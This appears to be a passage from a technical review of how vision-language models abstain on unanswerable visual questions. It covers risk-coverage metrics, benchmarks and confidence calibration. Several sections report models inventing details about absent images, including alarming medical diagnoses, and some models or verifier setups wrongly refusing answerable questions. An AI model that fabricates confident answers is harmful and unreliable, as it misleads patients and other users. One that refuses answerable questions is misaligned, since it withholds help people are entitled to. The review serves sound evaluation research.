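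However, a cautious user fears confident errors in particular. With a 10% risk limit, system B can answer three of the ten questions and system A can answer none. With a 20% limit, A can answer seven and B still only three. AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods across all thresholds, but a hospital with a given risk limit cannot use either area to decide which system to buy. Researchers have not settled on one measure. *ShiftGuard* still uses AURC, while *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both.

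### The first study on visual questions

Whitehead and colleagues brought selective prediction to visual question answering in 2022. They tested four models on 106,000 questions about web photographs from the VQA v2 dataset. The models chose from a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. Today's VLMs outperform them, so the numbers are out of date, but the study's design is still useful.

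Each VQA v2 question has ten human answers, and a model's answer can earn partial credit. It gets full credit if at least four people gave the same answer, and 0.3 if only one did. Risk is therefore the average credit lost on the questions the model answers.

The study compared three ways to estimate the model's confidence. The simplest was the softmax score, the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. The second, vector scaling, used labelled examples to adjust the model's raw scores separately for each possible answer. The third was the Selector, a small additional network that used the model's internal representations of the image, the question, their combination and the answer to predict how much credit the answer would get. Whitehead and colleagues trained the selection methods on 86,000 questions that were not in the test set.

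The table gives the results, in per cent, for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models. The last row is for a system that abstains exactly when its answer would be wrong.

| Selection method | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 5% risk | Coverage at 10% risk | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 6.83 | 34.08 | 54.00 | 82.30 |
| Vector scaling | 12.43 | 36.02 | 54.03 | 82.54 |
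| Selector | 15.66 | 37.92 | 55.81 | 82.74 |
| Perfect abstention | 65.71 | 71.86 | 77.79 | 87.51 |

The Selector more than doubled coverage at 1% risk, but at 20% risk it made almost no difference. Even at 1% risk, its coverage was less than a quarter of the maximum possible. Higher accuracy did not guarantee more coverage at low risk. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ViLBERT, but with softmax scores it had slightly less coverage at 1% risk (6.83% against 7.49%).

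The Selector's gain came from more than extra data. Adding its training questions to the main model's training set improved accuracy, but abstaining based on softmax scores still gave lower coverage at low risk than the Selector did. When the Selector received only the question as input, coverage was 0.02% at 1% risk but 76% at 20% risk, compared with 13% and 82% for the full version on the same validation data. So a selection function that does not use the image can still do fairly well at a loose risk limit. Training the Selector to predict partial credit gave 12.92% coverage at 1% risk, about twice the 6.51% from training it to predict only right or wrong.

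These figures are the highest coverage possible on the test data, with the threshold chosen after seeing the results. In practice, a designer has to choose the threshold beforehand. Whitehead and colleagues did this for one model using validation data, and the actual risk on the test data stayed close to the target, but both sets of questions came from the same dataset.

They also proposed a score for users who can put a price on errors. Effective Reliability gives an answer its credit if it has any, deducts c if it has none, and gives 0 for abstaining. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data to maximise this score. For CLIP-ViL, in points per 100 questions, the results were:

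| Selection method | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 47.68 | −153.27 | −2162.82 |
| Softmax score | 54.77 | 21.93 | 2.82 |
| Vector scaling | 55.00 | 23.16 | 5.29 |
| Selector | 55.47 | 25.93 | 8.00 |
| Perfect abstention | 70.01 | 70.01 | 70.01 |

A system that always abstains scores 0 at every value of c. At c = 100, the best method scored only 8 points higher, answering 11% of the questions with a risk of 0.6%. At c = 1, it answered 79% with a risk of 18%. Because a single error at c = 100 cancels a hundred right answers, mistakes in the answer key could distort the scores, so the researchers checked by hand every answer penalised at that setting. Most of the penalties were deserved, and removing the undeserved ones did not change the ranking of the methods.

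*Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to models that generate text. With a 10% risk limit, one such model, BLIP2, answered under 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires outside knowledge, and withheld 94% of its right answers. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew risk-coverage curves for image captions. An image has no single right caption, so the paper counted a caption as an error if its similarity to a human caption fell below a cut-off. The curves therefore depend on that cut-off as well as on the model.

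### What a curve from answerable questions leaves out

These measures show how a system treats unanswerable questions only if the test set contains some. Suppose the ten questions in the first table are all answerable, and the designer sets the threshold so that the system answers the top six, with a risk of 16.7%. Users then ask those ten questions and ten unanswerable ones. If all the unanswerable questions get confidence scores below the threshold, the risk stays at 16.7%. If they all score above it, the system gives 16 answers, 11 of them wrong or unsupported, and the risk is 69%.

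The original curve is the same in both cases because it depends only on the scores and correctness of answers to the answerable questions. A model that is good at ranking its misreadings below its correct answers may also be good at noticing a missing label, but only a test with missing labels can show whether it is. Whitehead and colleagues aimed to predict a model's uncertainty, not whether a question was inherently unanswerable. Even so, some of the questions on which their systems abstained turned out to be ambiguous or unanswerable. They also noted that an earlier selection method for text questions had failed on unanswerable questions from the same subject area.

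An obvious remedy is to add unanswerable questions to the test set and count every answer to them as an error. If half the questions are unanswerable, risk at full coverage is at least 50% however capable the model is, and an ideal system answers only the other half, so its coverage is 50%. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the share of unanswerable questions, which the benchmark's designer usually chooses.

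With a mixed test set, a system can also use two scores. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) does this for image classifiers that may receive inputs unlike their training data. The system accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds, and for each level of coverage the measure uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk. For a VLM, one score could estimate whether the image supports an answer and the other whether the model's answer is correct. The resulting area is optimistic because it assumes the designer always finds the best pair of thresholds.

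### Scoring both kinds of question

Many VLMs abstain by writing "I can't tell" and provide no confidence score. Such a model has a single coverage and a single risk for a given prompt, so its results can't be plotted as a risk-coverage curve. Benchmarks with both answerable and unanswerable questions therefore tend to score the model's decisions to answer or abstain.

The five outcomes introduced with the selection function are enough to define these scores. Let R be the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers to answerable questions, F the number of false abstentions, C the number of correct abstentions, and U the number of answers to unanswerable questions. The two basic measures are

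answerable accuracy = R / (R + W + F),

unanswerable accuracy = C / (C + U).

A model can maximise its accuracy on unanswerable questions by always abstaining, and accuracy on answerable questions alone gives it no reason to abstain. Averaging the two accuracies still gives a model that always abstains 50%. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum. It is close to zero whenever either accuracy is. For example, one open model that was instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient reached 93.8% on the unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA but only 6.1% on the answerable ones. The ordinary average is 50%, but the harmonic mean is 11.5%. Without the instruction, the accuracies were 33.2% and 37.5%, and the harmonic mean was 35.2%.

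To measure dual accuracy, Miyai and colleagues pair each standard question with an altered version that has no valid answer, and they give a model credit only if it handles both correctly. Dual accuracy therefore can't exceed accuracy on the standard questions, and it can be far lower. In 2024, the open model LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.4% of the standard questions correctly with a prompt designed for accuracy. With a basic prompt, its dual accuracy was 0.6% when the altered version lacked the correct option. Pairing keeps the topic and general difficulty the same across both versions, but it isn't available for questions like those in VizWiz, which users asked only once.

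Madhusudhan and colleagues also report a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a standard measure of agreement between predictions and true categories. It is normally 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their version treats answers to unanswerable questions as an additional kind of error:

MCC = (R·C − (W + U)·F) / √[(R + W + U)(R + F)(C + W + U)(C + F)].

To compare the measures, suppose a test has 100 matched pairs and a model is right on 70% of the answerable questions it answers. The "selective" model in the last row abstains on 10 answerable and 80 unanswerable questions. All values except the MCC are percentages.

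| Policy | Answerable accuracy | Unanswerable accuracy | Harmonic mean | Dual accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Never abstains | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Abstains at random half the time | 35 | 50 | 41.2 | 17.5 | −0.15 |
| Selective | 63 | 80 | 70.5 | 43 to 63 | 0.48 |

Both extreme policies get a harmonic mean of zero, but a coin-toss policy still scores fairly well. Its dual accuracy is lower because it rarely gets both halves of a pair right. For the selective model, the two separate accuracies only limit dual accuracy to a range. The exact value depends on how often the model's successes fall on the same pairs.

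The MCC is undefined for a policy that always answers or always abstains, because its formula then divides zero by zero. Madhusudhan and colleagues leave those entries blank, but they list 0 for a confidence baseline that also abstained on every question. They also list 0 for random abstention, which is the expected value of an ordinary MCC that only compares whether the model answered with whether the question was answerable. Their extended formula also counts wrong answers to answerable questions, and it gives roughly −0.2 for the random policy's accuracies on their exam questions (30% and 49%). A score near zero on this version may therefore be better than chance.

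The extended MCC has a more serious problem if errors are worse than abstentions, because it can rank a model that answers wrongly above one that abstains. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 answerable questions right and abstain on 60 of 100 unanswerable ones. On the other 40 answerable questions, the first model gives wrong answers and the second abstains. Both have a harmonic mean of 60%, but the first has an MCC of 0.43 and the second only 0.20. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point and an abstention scores 0, the order reverses, with the first model scoring −20 and the second 20.

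Publishing all five counts avoids this difficulty. A reader who assigns each error a penalty of c can then compute the average score as (R − c(W + U)) / (R + W + F + C + U), and can give W and U different penalties.

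## How often current models abstain when they should

With an ordinary prompt, most vision-language models tested in 2025 and 2026 answered the great majority of questions whose answers could not be determined from the image. They abstained far more often when the prompt warned them about mistakes or asked whether the question was answerable, but many then also declined to answer questions they could have answered.

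The tests covered the GPT-5 series, Claude models up to version 4.5, Gemini models up to 3.8 Flash, and open models up to Qwen3.8-27B. They did not include the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models, which were the most capable available by December 2026, so their abstention rates may differ.

### When the image is missing

A missing image ought to be the easiest case, because the model doesn't have to judge what a picture shows. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans to number plates, and sent them to models as text with no image attached. One question was what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers added no instructions, except a request to answer from the image at the end of a few ambiguous questions. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each response mentioned the missing image or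 expressed any uncertainty, and counted a response that did neither as a mirage.

On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. Some responses were obviously invented because they contradicted each other. When asked about the same absent newspaper, one setting of Gemini 3 Pro identified its language as Spanish and another identified it as Chinese, and both quoted text from it.

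Small additions to the prompt made this worse. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark testing, most of them produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Software that passes images to a model may add a line like this automatically, so after a failed upload the model could be told that an image is attached when it isn't. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that other software uses, but adding the attachment line removed that advantage.

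The researchers used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis.

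Asadi and colleagues found that models kept most of their benchmark accuracy without images, but this is weaker evidence about abstention. Most of the prompts required the model to select exactly one answer, so abstaining would have broken the instructions. Some of the retained accuracy is also luck, since one of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, which random guessing gets right about half the time.

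Luck does not explain all of the models' accuracy without images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 was right 48% of the time without the images, compared with 25% for random guessing and 76% with the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on the text of 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

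OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a much lower figure for missing images. When the company removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on still gave confident answers 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the older model o3. Training is a likely reason for the improvement. According to the GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI had removed images and other essential content from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them.

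It is less clear why this 9% is so far below the average of over 60%, since Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and neither group ran the other's test. OpenAI's test doesn't look much easier, because o3 failed it almost every time. But all its questions came from one chart benchmark, whereas the other test covered 20 categories, and GPT-5 may notice missing images most reliably in tasks that resemble its training. The 9% is also for one model with reasoning on, while the higher figure averages several companies' models, some of which had reasoning off or reduced. The scoring also differed, since OpenAI counted deceptive responses, while Asadi and colleagues counted every response that mentioned neither a missing image nor any doubt.

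Another result in the system card suggests that the training had a narrower effect than the chart test implies. On AbstentionBench, a benchmark of underspecified and unanswerable questions for language models, GPT-5 with reasoning abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. That improvement is modest compared with the drop from 87% to 9% on the chart test.

### When the answer has been removed

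An image can also lack the information needed to answer a question. Madhusudhan and colleagues built the MM-AQA benchmark to test this. It has 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable. They made 253 of these by altering questions from MMMU, a collection of university-level exam questions with images, and 689 by altering questions about long documents from MMLongBench-Doc. They damaged some images, for instance by covering at least 70% of the image with black rectangles. In other cases, they instead rewrote the question to ask for something the image could not show. For the documents, they hid pages, changed numbers, or changed the question to ask about a year the document did not cover.

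MoHoBench put more than 12,000 unanswerable questions to 28 models. MM-AQA covers only three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B), but it also tests systems in which one model checks another's answers.

The ordinary prompt instructed the model to think carefully and give a direct answer if it could clearly answer the question, but did not mention abstaining. A second version added a warning that any wrong answer could have extreme consequences, including prison for the person asking, and an instruction to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. In a third setup, a verifier model, instructed to look for flaws in the answer and gaps in the evidence, could approve the answer or replace it with "I Don't Know".

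The results in the table are percentages. "Right" is the share of answerable questions that the system answered correctly, and "abstained" is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The verifier columns show results for the ordinary prompt without the warning.

| Model and type of question | Right, ordinary | Right, warned | Right, verifier | Abstained, ordinary | Abstained, warned | Abstained, verifier |
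|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, exams | 60.7 | 59.7 | 38.2 | 1.2 | 41.7 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5, exams | 68.3 | 61.8 | 53.6 | 4.9 | 37.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, exams | 50.0 | 47.3 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 18.2 | 56.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, documents | 67.3 | 64.6 | 46.2 | 17.0 | 71.2 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5, documents | 62.9 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, documents | 58.2 | 59.8 | 45.0 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 64.4 |

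With the ordinary prompt, Sonnet abstained on 3 of the 253 unanswerable exam questions. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to notice missing images, answered more than 95% of the unanswerable questions of both types. That training therefore seems to have helped little when an image was present but useless.

The warning greatly increased abstention, with a fairly small drop in right answers of at most 6.5 percentage points. The models must therefore have had some ability to tell answerable from unanswerable questions that the ordinary prompt did not bring out. But the warning both threatened prison for an error and offered "I Don't Know" as an acceptable reply. The experiment can't show which of these mattered more, or whether calmly permitting abstention would have worked as well as the threat.

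Telling the models to reason step by step did not help by itself. With that instruction, Sonnet abstained on 1.6% of the unanswerable exam questions. When the researchers instead told Sonnet to assess what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, it abstained on 62.8% and still answered 64.3% of the answerable exam questions correctly. Both figures are higher than those for the warning. On documents, the same instruction raised abstention to 82.8% but reduced correct answers to 46.4%.

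### What the verifier costs

The verifier produced the highest abstention rates, reaching 95.2% for Sonnet on documents when combined with the warning and step-by-step reasoning. It also discarded many right answers. The researchers instructed it to treat approving an incorrect answer as worse than abstaining, and to abstain if evidence was missing or the answer seemed wrong or badly reasoned. Its high abstention rate on unanswerable questions therefore doesn't show that it could distinguish a missing answer from a doubtful one.

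The published percentages give approximate counts for Sonnet's 553 exam questions. Alone, with the ordinary prompt, Sonnet answered 182 of the 300 answerable questions correctly and 118 incorrectly, and it answered 250 unanswerable ones. With the verifier, the system gave about 115 right and 35 wrong answers to answerable questions, abstained on the other 150 or so, and answered about 43 unanswerable ones. If Sonnet's first answers were the same in both runs, the verifier blocked about 83 wrong answers to answerable questions and 67 right ones.

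Whether that is a good trade depends on c, the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, the total scores at c = 1 are −186 for Sonnet alone, about −75 with the warning and about +37 with the verifier. The high share of unanswerable questions helps the verifier, but even on the answerable questions alone it scores higher at c = 1, with about 80 points against 64. However, its total over all 553 questions is negative when c is above 1.5, a low limit for a system meant for high-stakes use, and a system that always abstained would then do better.

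Letting the two models exchange feedback for up to three rounds did not remove the trade-off. On the exam questions, GPT-5's share of right answers rose from 53.6% with a single check to 59.1%, but its abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 61.7% to 45.8%. None of the three models exceeded 65% on both measures in any arrangement, although Sonnet with only the warning came close on documents, with 64.6% and 71.2%.

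Madhusudhan and colleagues estimate that human experts would score far higher. They based this estimate on human and model results on other tests, and nobody has measured how well people do on MM-AQA itself.

### Which alterations models notice

Madhusudhan and colleagues checked which alterations were hardest to detect in one setup, Sonnet 4.5 with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

| Type of question | Alteration | Unanswerable questions | Abstained |
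|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | Question rewritten to ask for something unavailable | 65 | 78.5% |
| Exams | Ambiguity or contradiction added to the question | 48 | 45.8% |
| Exams | Image blurred, darkened or crossed with bars | 60 | 43.3% |
| Exams | Image masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence hidden or blurred | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
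| Documents | Question moved outside the document's period | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

The researchers suggest that models abstain when the problem is explicit, such as a hidden page or a question that makes no sense, but try to recover an answer when damaged evidence remains. A partly masked diagram with an intact question still looks solvable. This explanation fits most of the table, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it separately. Some groups are also small, so the order of the middle ones could easily change.

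Guessing may account for some of the poor result on masked images. The exam questions came with answer choices, and GPT-5.1 scored 48% on MMMU-Pro from the text alone. Sonnet may have answered questions about masked diagrams by picking a plausible option rather than by inventing the diagram's contents. The reported figures don't separate the two, since both count as answering an unanswerable question.

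The low rate for contradictory notes may be more defensible, because the researchers left the original document intact, including the correct evidence, and only added a conflicting note at the end. A careful human reader might trust the document over the note and answer accordingly. MM-AQA counts that as an error, which is reasonable if both sources deserve equal trust, but trusting the document is quite different from inventing a number on a hidden page.

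Madhusudhan and colleagues had two VLMs judge whether each altered question was unanswerable, without showing them the original. The researchers accepted the question if both models called it unanswerable, rejected or reworked it if both could answer it, and had people review it if the models disagreed. Human annotators then confirmed 98% of a sample. The two VLMs came from the same families as the models under test, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. If anything, this should have made the benchmark easier for those families by removing alterations they failed to notice. Models similar to those tested had also recognised many of these questions as unanswerable when asked to judge them, yet the tested models answered nearly all of them under the ordinary prompt.

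### Asking for an answer and asking whether there is one

He and Chen measured that difference directly with VAD-R, their benchmark of questions about unedited photographs. They asked each model the same questions in two ways. In the first, the model received only the photograph and the question, and another model, Qwen3.6-27B, classified its reply as an answer or an abstention. In the second, an added instruction told the model to reply yes or no to whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

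The test set has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. The first two columns show the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained or replied no. The last two show the percentage of answerable questions to which it gave an answer, right or wrong, or replied yes.

| Model | Unanswerable: direct question | Unanswerable: yes/no | Answerable: direct question | Answerable: yes/no |
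|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 open models | 11.4 | 78.0 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| Average of 3 closed models | 16.3 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 90.1 |

When given only the question, every model abstained on less than a quarter of the unanswerable ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, never abstained. The yes/no instruction raised the rates greatly, but the high rates are misleading without the results on answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 98.7% of the unanswerable questions mainly because it said no to most questions, including 62% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini recognised fewer unanswerable questions but was far better at distinguishing them from answerable ones.

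If 28.6% of users' questions were unanswerable, as in VizWiz, and the three closed models' average rates still held, the models would output "no" for about 27 unanswerable questions and 23 answerable ones out of every 100. If a system abstained whenever it got a "no", almost half of its abstentions would be on answerable questions.

He and Chen interpret the gap as a failure to act on information that the models already have, and they support this with measurements of the models' internal states. The behavioural results fit that view, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the models use a different threshold for abstaining in each test. When asked the question directly, the open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones, as they would if they abstained only in the most obvious cases. In the yes/no test, they rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable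 questions and 22.8% of the answerable ones. A change in threshold alone could produce this difference, so the yes/no instruction may not have made the models better at judging evidence.

Models did worst on counting questions. With direct questions, every model abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions, whereas Qwen3.6-27B abstained on 71% of the unanswerable questions about where things were. When objects are crowded or partly hidden, models may give an estimate such as "at least seven", which a classifier with only two categories has to label as either an answer or an abstention.

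The abstention rates are for unusually difficult questions and don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. He and Chen kept only the roughly one-third of candidate questions whose answerability was hardest to predict from the wording. Qwen3.6-27B then checked the 4,066 remaining unanswerable candidates against the photographs and approved 926. This selection favours Qwen3.6-27B in the yes/no test, because that model had already accepted every unanswerable question as unanswerable. A person who checked 100 test questions found 93 correctly labelled, 6 mislabelled and 1 borderline, so small differences between models are unreliable.

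All three closed models are their companies' smaller, cheaper versions, and the largest open model has 27 billion parameters. Larger open Qwen models did somewhat better with direct questions (13.3% at 3 billion parameters, about 23% at 27 billion), but they also come from different generations. Extrapolating from them to the most capable systems would be risky.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

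He and Chen filtered their questions so strictly because they suspected that older benchmarks let a model recognise unanswerable questions without comparing the image with the question. To check, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question or only the image, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations to predict whether the original pair was answerable. If answerability depended on the combination of image and question, the classifier should predict poorly from either one alone.

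| Benchmark | Accuracy from question alone | Accuracy from image alone |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 47.6% |

MM-UPD, a benchmark by Miyai and colleagues, removes or replaces the options in multiple-choice questions. Without seeing an image, the classifier identified missing options 99.8% of the time and mismatched options 98.1% of the time. The second result is hardly a defect, because a list of colours obviously doesn't answer a question about a person's age. From images alone, the classifier also identified 74.7% of the cases in which the researchers had paired a question with an unrelated picture. This is more worrying, because a picture alone should contain no clue about whether a question fits it, so the two sets of pictures must have differed in some other way.

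TUBench covers tables, geometry, computer code and ordinary photographs. It makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and the classifier could detect this from the image alone 99.7% of the time. A model that learned to abstain whenever it saw a blank cell would do extremely well on the table questions, but would wrongly abstain when a user asked about a different cell in the same table. On UNK-VQA, the classifier's accuracy of 54% is no better than always guessing "unanswerable", the more common label.

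VAD-R's figures are close to chance partly because He and Chen removed questions that a similar classifier could predict from the wording. A different classifier might still find clues that this one missed.

The audit did not rescore any model on the older benchmarks or show that the models had used these shortcuts. He and Chen trained their classifier on thousands of labelled examples, whereas general-purpose models are usually tested without having seen any. High scores on MM-UPD and TUBench are now weaker evidence that a model compares the question with the image, especially if its developers trained it on similarly constructed examples.

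Low scores on these benchmarks are still informative, because the models failed despite having an easy clue. LLaVA-1.5, for example, had a dual accuracy of 0.6% on questions with a missing option. On TUBench's tables, GPT-4o had an F1 score of only 59.6 out of 100. This score combines how many unanswerable questions a model finds with how often its abstentions are correct. Any system that abstained whenever a table had a blank cell would have scored close to 100.

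## Whether a model's confidence tells right answers from wrong ones

A developer can compute a confidence score for every answer and withhold the answers that score below a threshold, instead of relying on the model to write "I can't tell". The score may come from the model's token probabilities, a confidence number in the model's output, a comparison of several answers, or a separate model. Right answers should score higher than wrong ones. For some uses, the scores must also match the probability that an answer is right, and scores can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

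### Calibration and ranking

A model is perfectly calibrated if its answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a real model falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

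ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9 and another 50 a confidence of 0.6, and that 35 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. The ECE is

(50/100) × |0.7 − 0.9| + (50/100) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10.

A low ECE does not make a score useful for abstaining. Because 65 of the 100 answers are right, the ECE would be zero if the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.65, but any threshold would then accept either all the answers or none. Researchers therefore measure ranking separately, often with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

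Correcting the calibration also doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. Replacing every 0.9 in the example with 0.7 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the order of the answers and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. The correction still matters when the threshold is computed from Chow's rule. If a correct answer gains 1 point, an error loses 4 and abstaining scores 0, the threshold is 0.8. The system then gives the first 50 answers with the original scores and loses 25 points overall (35 − 4 × 15), but abstains on everything with the corrected scores and loses nothing.

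The usual correction is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score z_j for each possible answer j before converting these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all of them by the same number T first:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and designers choose the T that gives the best calibration on labelled examples. Changing T can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, but only when there are three or more possible answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example in which one input's confidence falls from 0.576 at T = 1 to 0.411 at T = 3, while another's falls from 0.512 to 0.428. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps require unusual combinations of raw scores, so they have little effect on the risk-coverage curve.

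### What separates a real selector from a perfect one

If a model is right on 60% of questions, a perfect selection function would let it answer those questions and decline the rest. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between this ideal and a real system to five sources. The input may not determine the answer, so even the best possible model would sometimes be wrong. The model may be weaker than the best possible one. The confidence score may rank wrong answers above right ones. The designers may have too few examples to estimate the threshold and the accuracy precisely. Incomplete training or a change in the data may also widen the gap.

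Rescaling the scores addresses none of these directly. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left the distance to the ideal largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because the networks disagreed on difficult images and averaging changed how the images ranked by confidence. This method requires training and running all five networks.

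Rabanser and Papernot also advise against vector scaling, because other researchers found that it harmed the ranking. But in the study by Whitehead and colleagues, it nearly doubled coverage at 1% risk. Since vector scaling can reorder answers in ways that improve or worsen the ranking, designers should check the risk-coverage curve as well as the ECE.

An input that leaves the answer open limits how well any confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones. If a photograph does not show the expiry date, no score computed from it can tell a correct guess from a wrong one, though a good score can still rank both guesses at the bottom. In a small test with the text model Gemma 3 4B, the area between the real and ideal curves was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of a set of exam questions and 0.316 on the quarter with the least clear answers.

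### Token probability

The confidence score that takes the least compute uses the probabilities the model already computes, for example by averaging them over the tokens of the answer. This needs no extra calls to the model, but it requires access to the probabilities, which Madhusudhan and colleagues could not get for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The average token probability measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. In "The expiry date on this bottle is 12 March", most of the words are easy to predict once the sentence has begun. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that carries the date has 0.3, the average is still 0.92. The average can also be low when a model puts most of its probability on one answer, because that probability may be split among many phrasings.

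Token probability can nevertheless work well for telling right short answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small open models on 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish, and then repeated the test with the photographs degraded in 18 ways. When the photographs had lost most of their resolution, Qwen2-VL-2B was still right 92% of the time. Its average token probability had an AUROC of 0.95, while its stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than chance.

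These figures rest on about eight wrong answers. The main comparison, 0.92 against 0.49 on clean photographs, rests on about one, because the model was right 99% of the time. The effect was weaker for the second model, SmolVLM, and several of its results were indistinguishable from chance. The study therefore gives at best a rough idea of how large the advantage of token probability is.

### Stated confidence

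An alternative is to ask the model how confident it is, which uses a few extra tokens and works with any model that accepts text. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro found in 2024 that vision-language models were badly overconfident when asked, and later studies have mostly found the same.

The largest of these studies, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), asked ten models to answer questions and state their confidence on benchmarks covering exam questions, videos, facts and mathematics. The table shows results for six of the models on MMMU-Pro and on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams.

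| Model | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | ECE, MMMU-Pro | Accuracy, MathVision | ECE, MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4.1's average stated confidence was about 97% on both benchmarks, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on the second. o3's average confidence can't have been above 78.4% on the first benchmark or 67.1% on the second, so it probably fell along with accuracy.

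Xuan and colleagues attribute the better results of o3 and o4-mini to training that lets them use images within their reasoning, for instance by zooming in. That may be right, but only two of the ten models tested have this ability, both from OpenAI, and o4-mini's ECE on MathVision is three times o3's. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The study reports ECE but not AUROC, so it shows that most of the stated confidence levels were too high, but not how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

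Training can improve both measures. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for its visual perception and its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean, so scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested the method on ten benchmarks, most of them mathematical. For the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered the average ECE from 0.402 to 0.081 and raised the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.768. Elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model better figures, 0.275 and 0.664, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though the trained model does better than either set of untrained figures.

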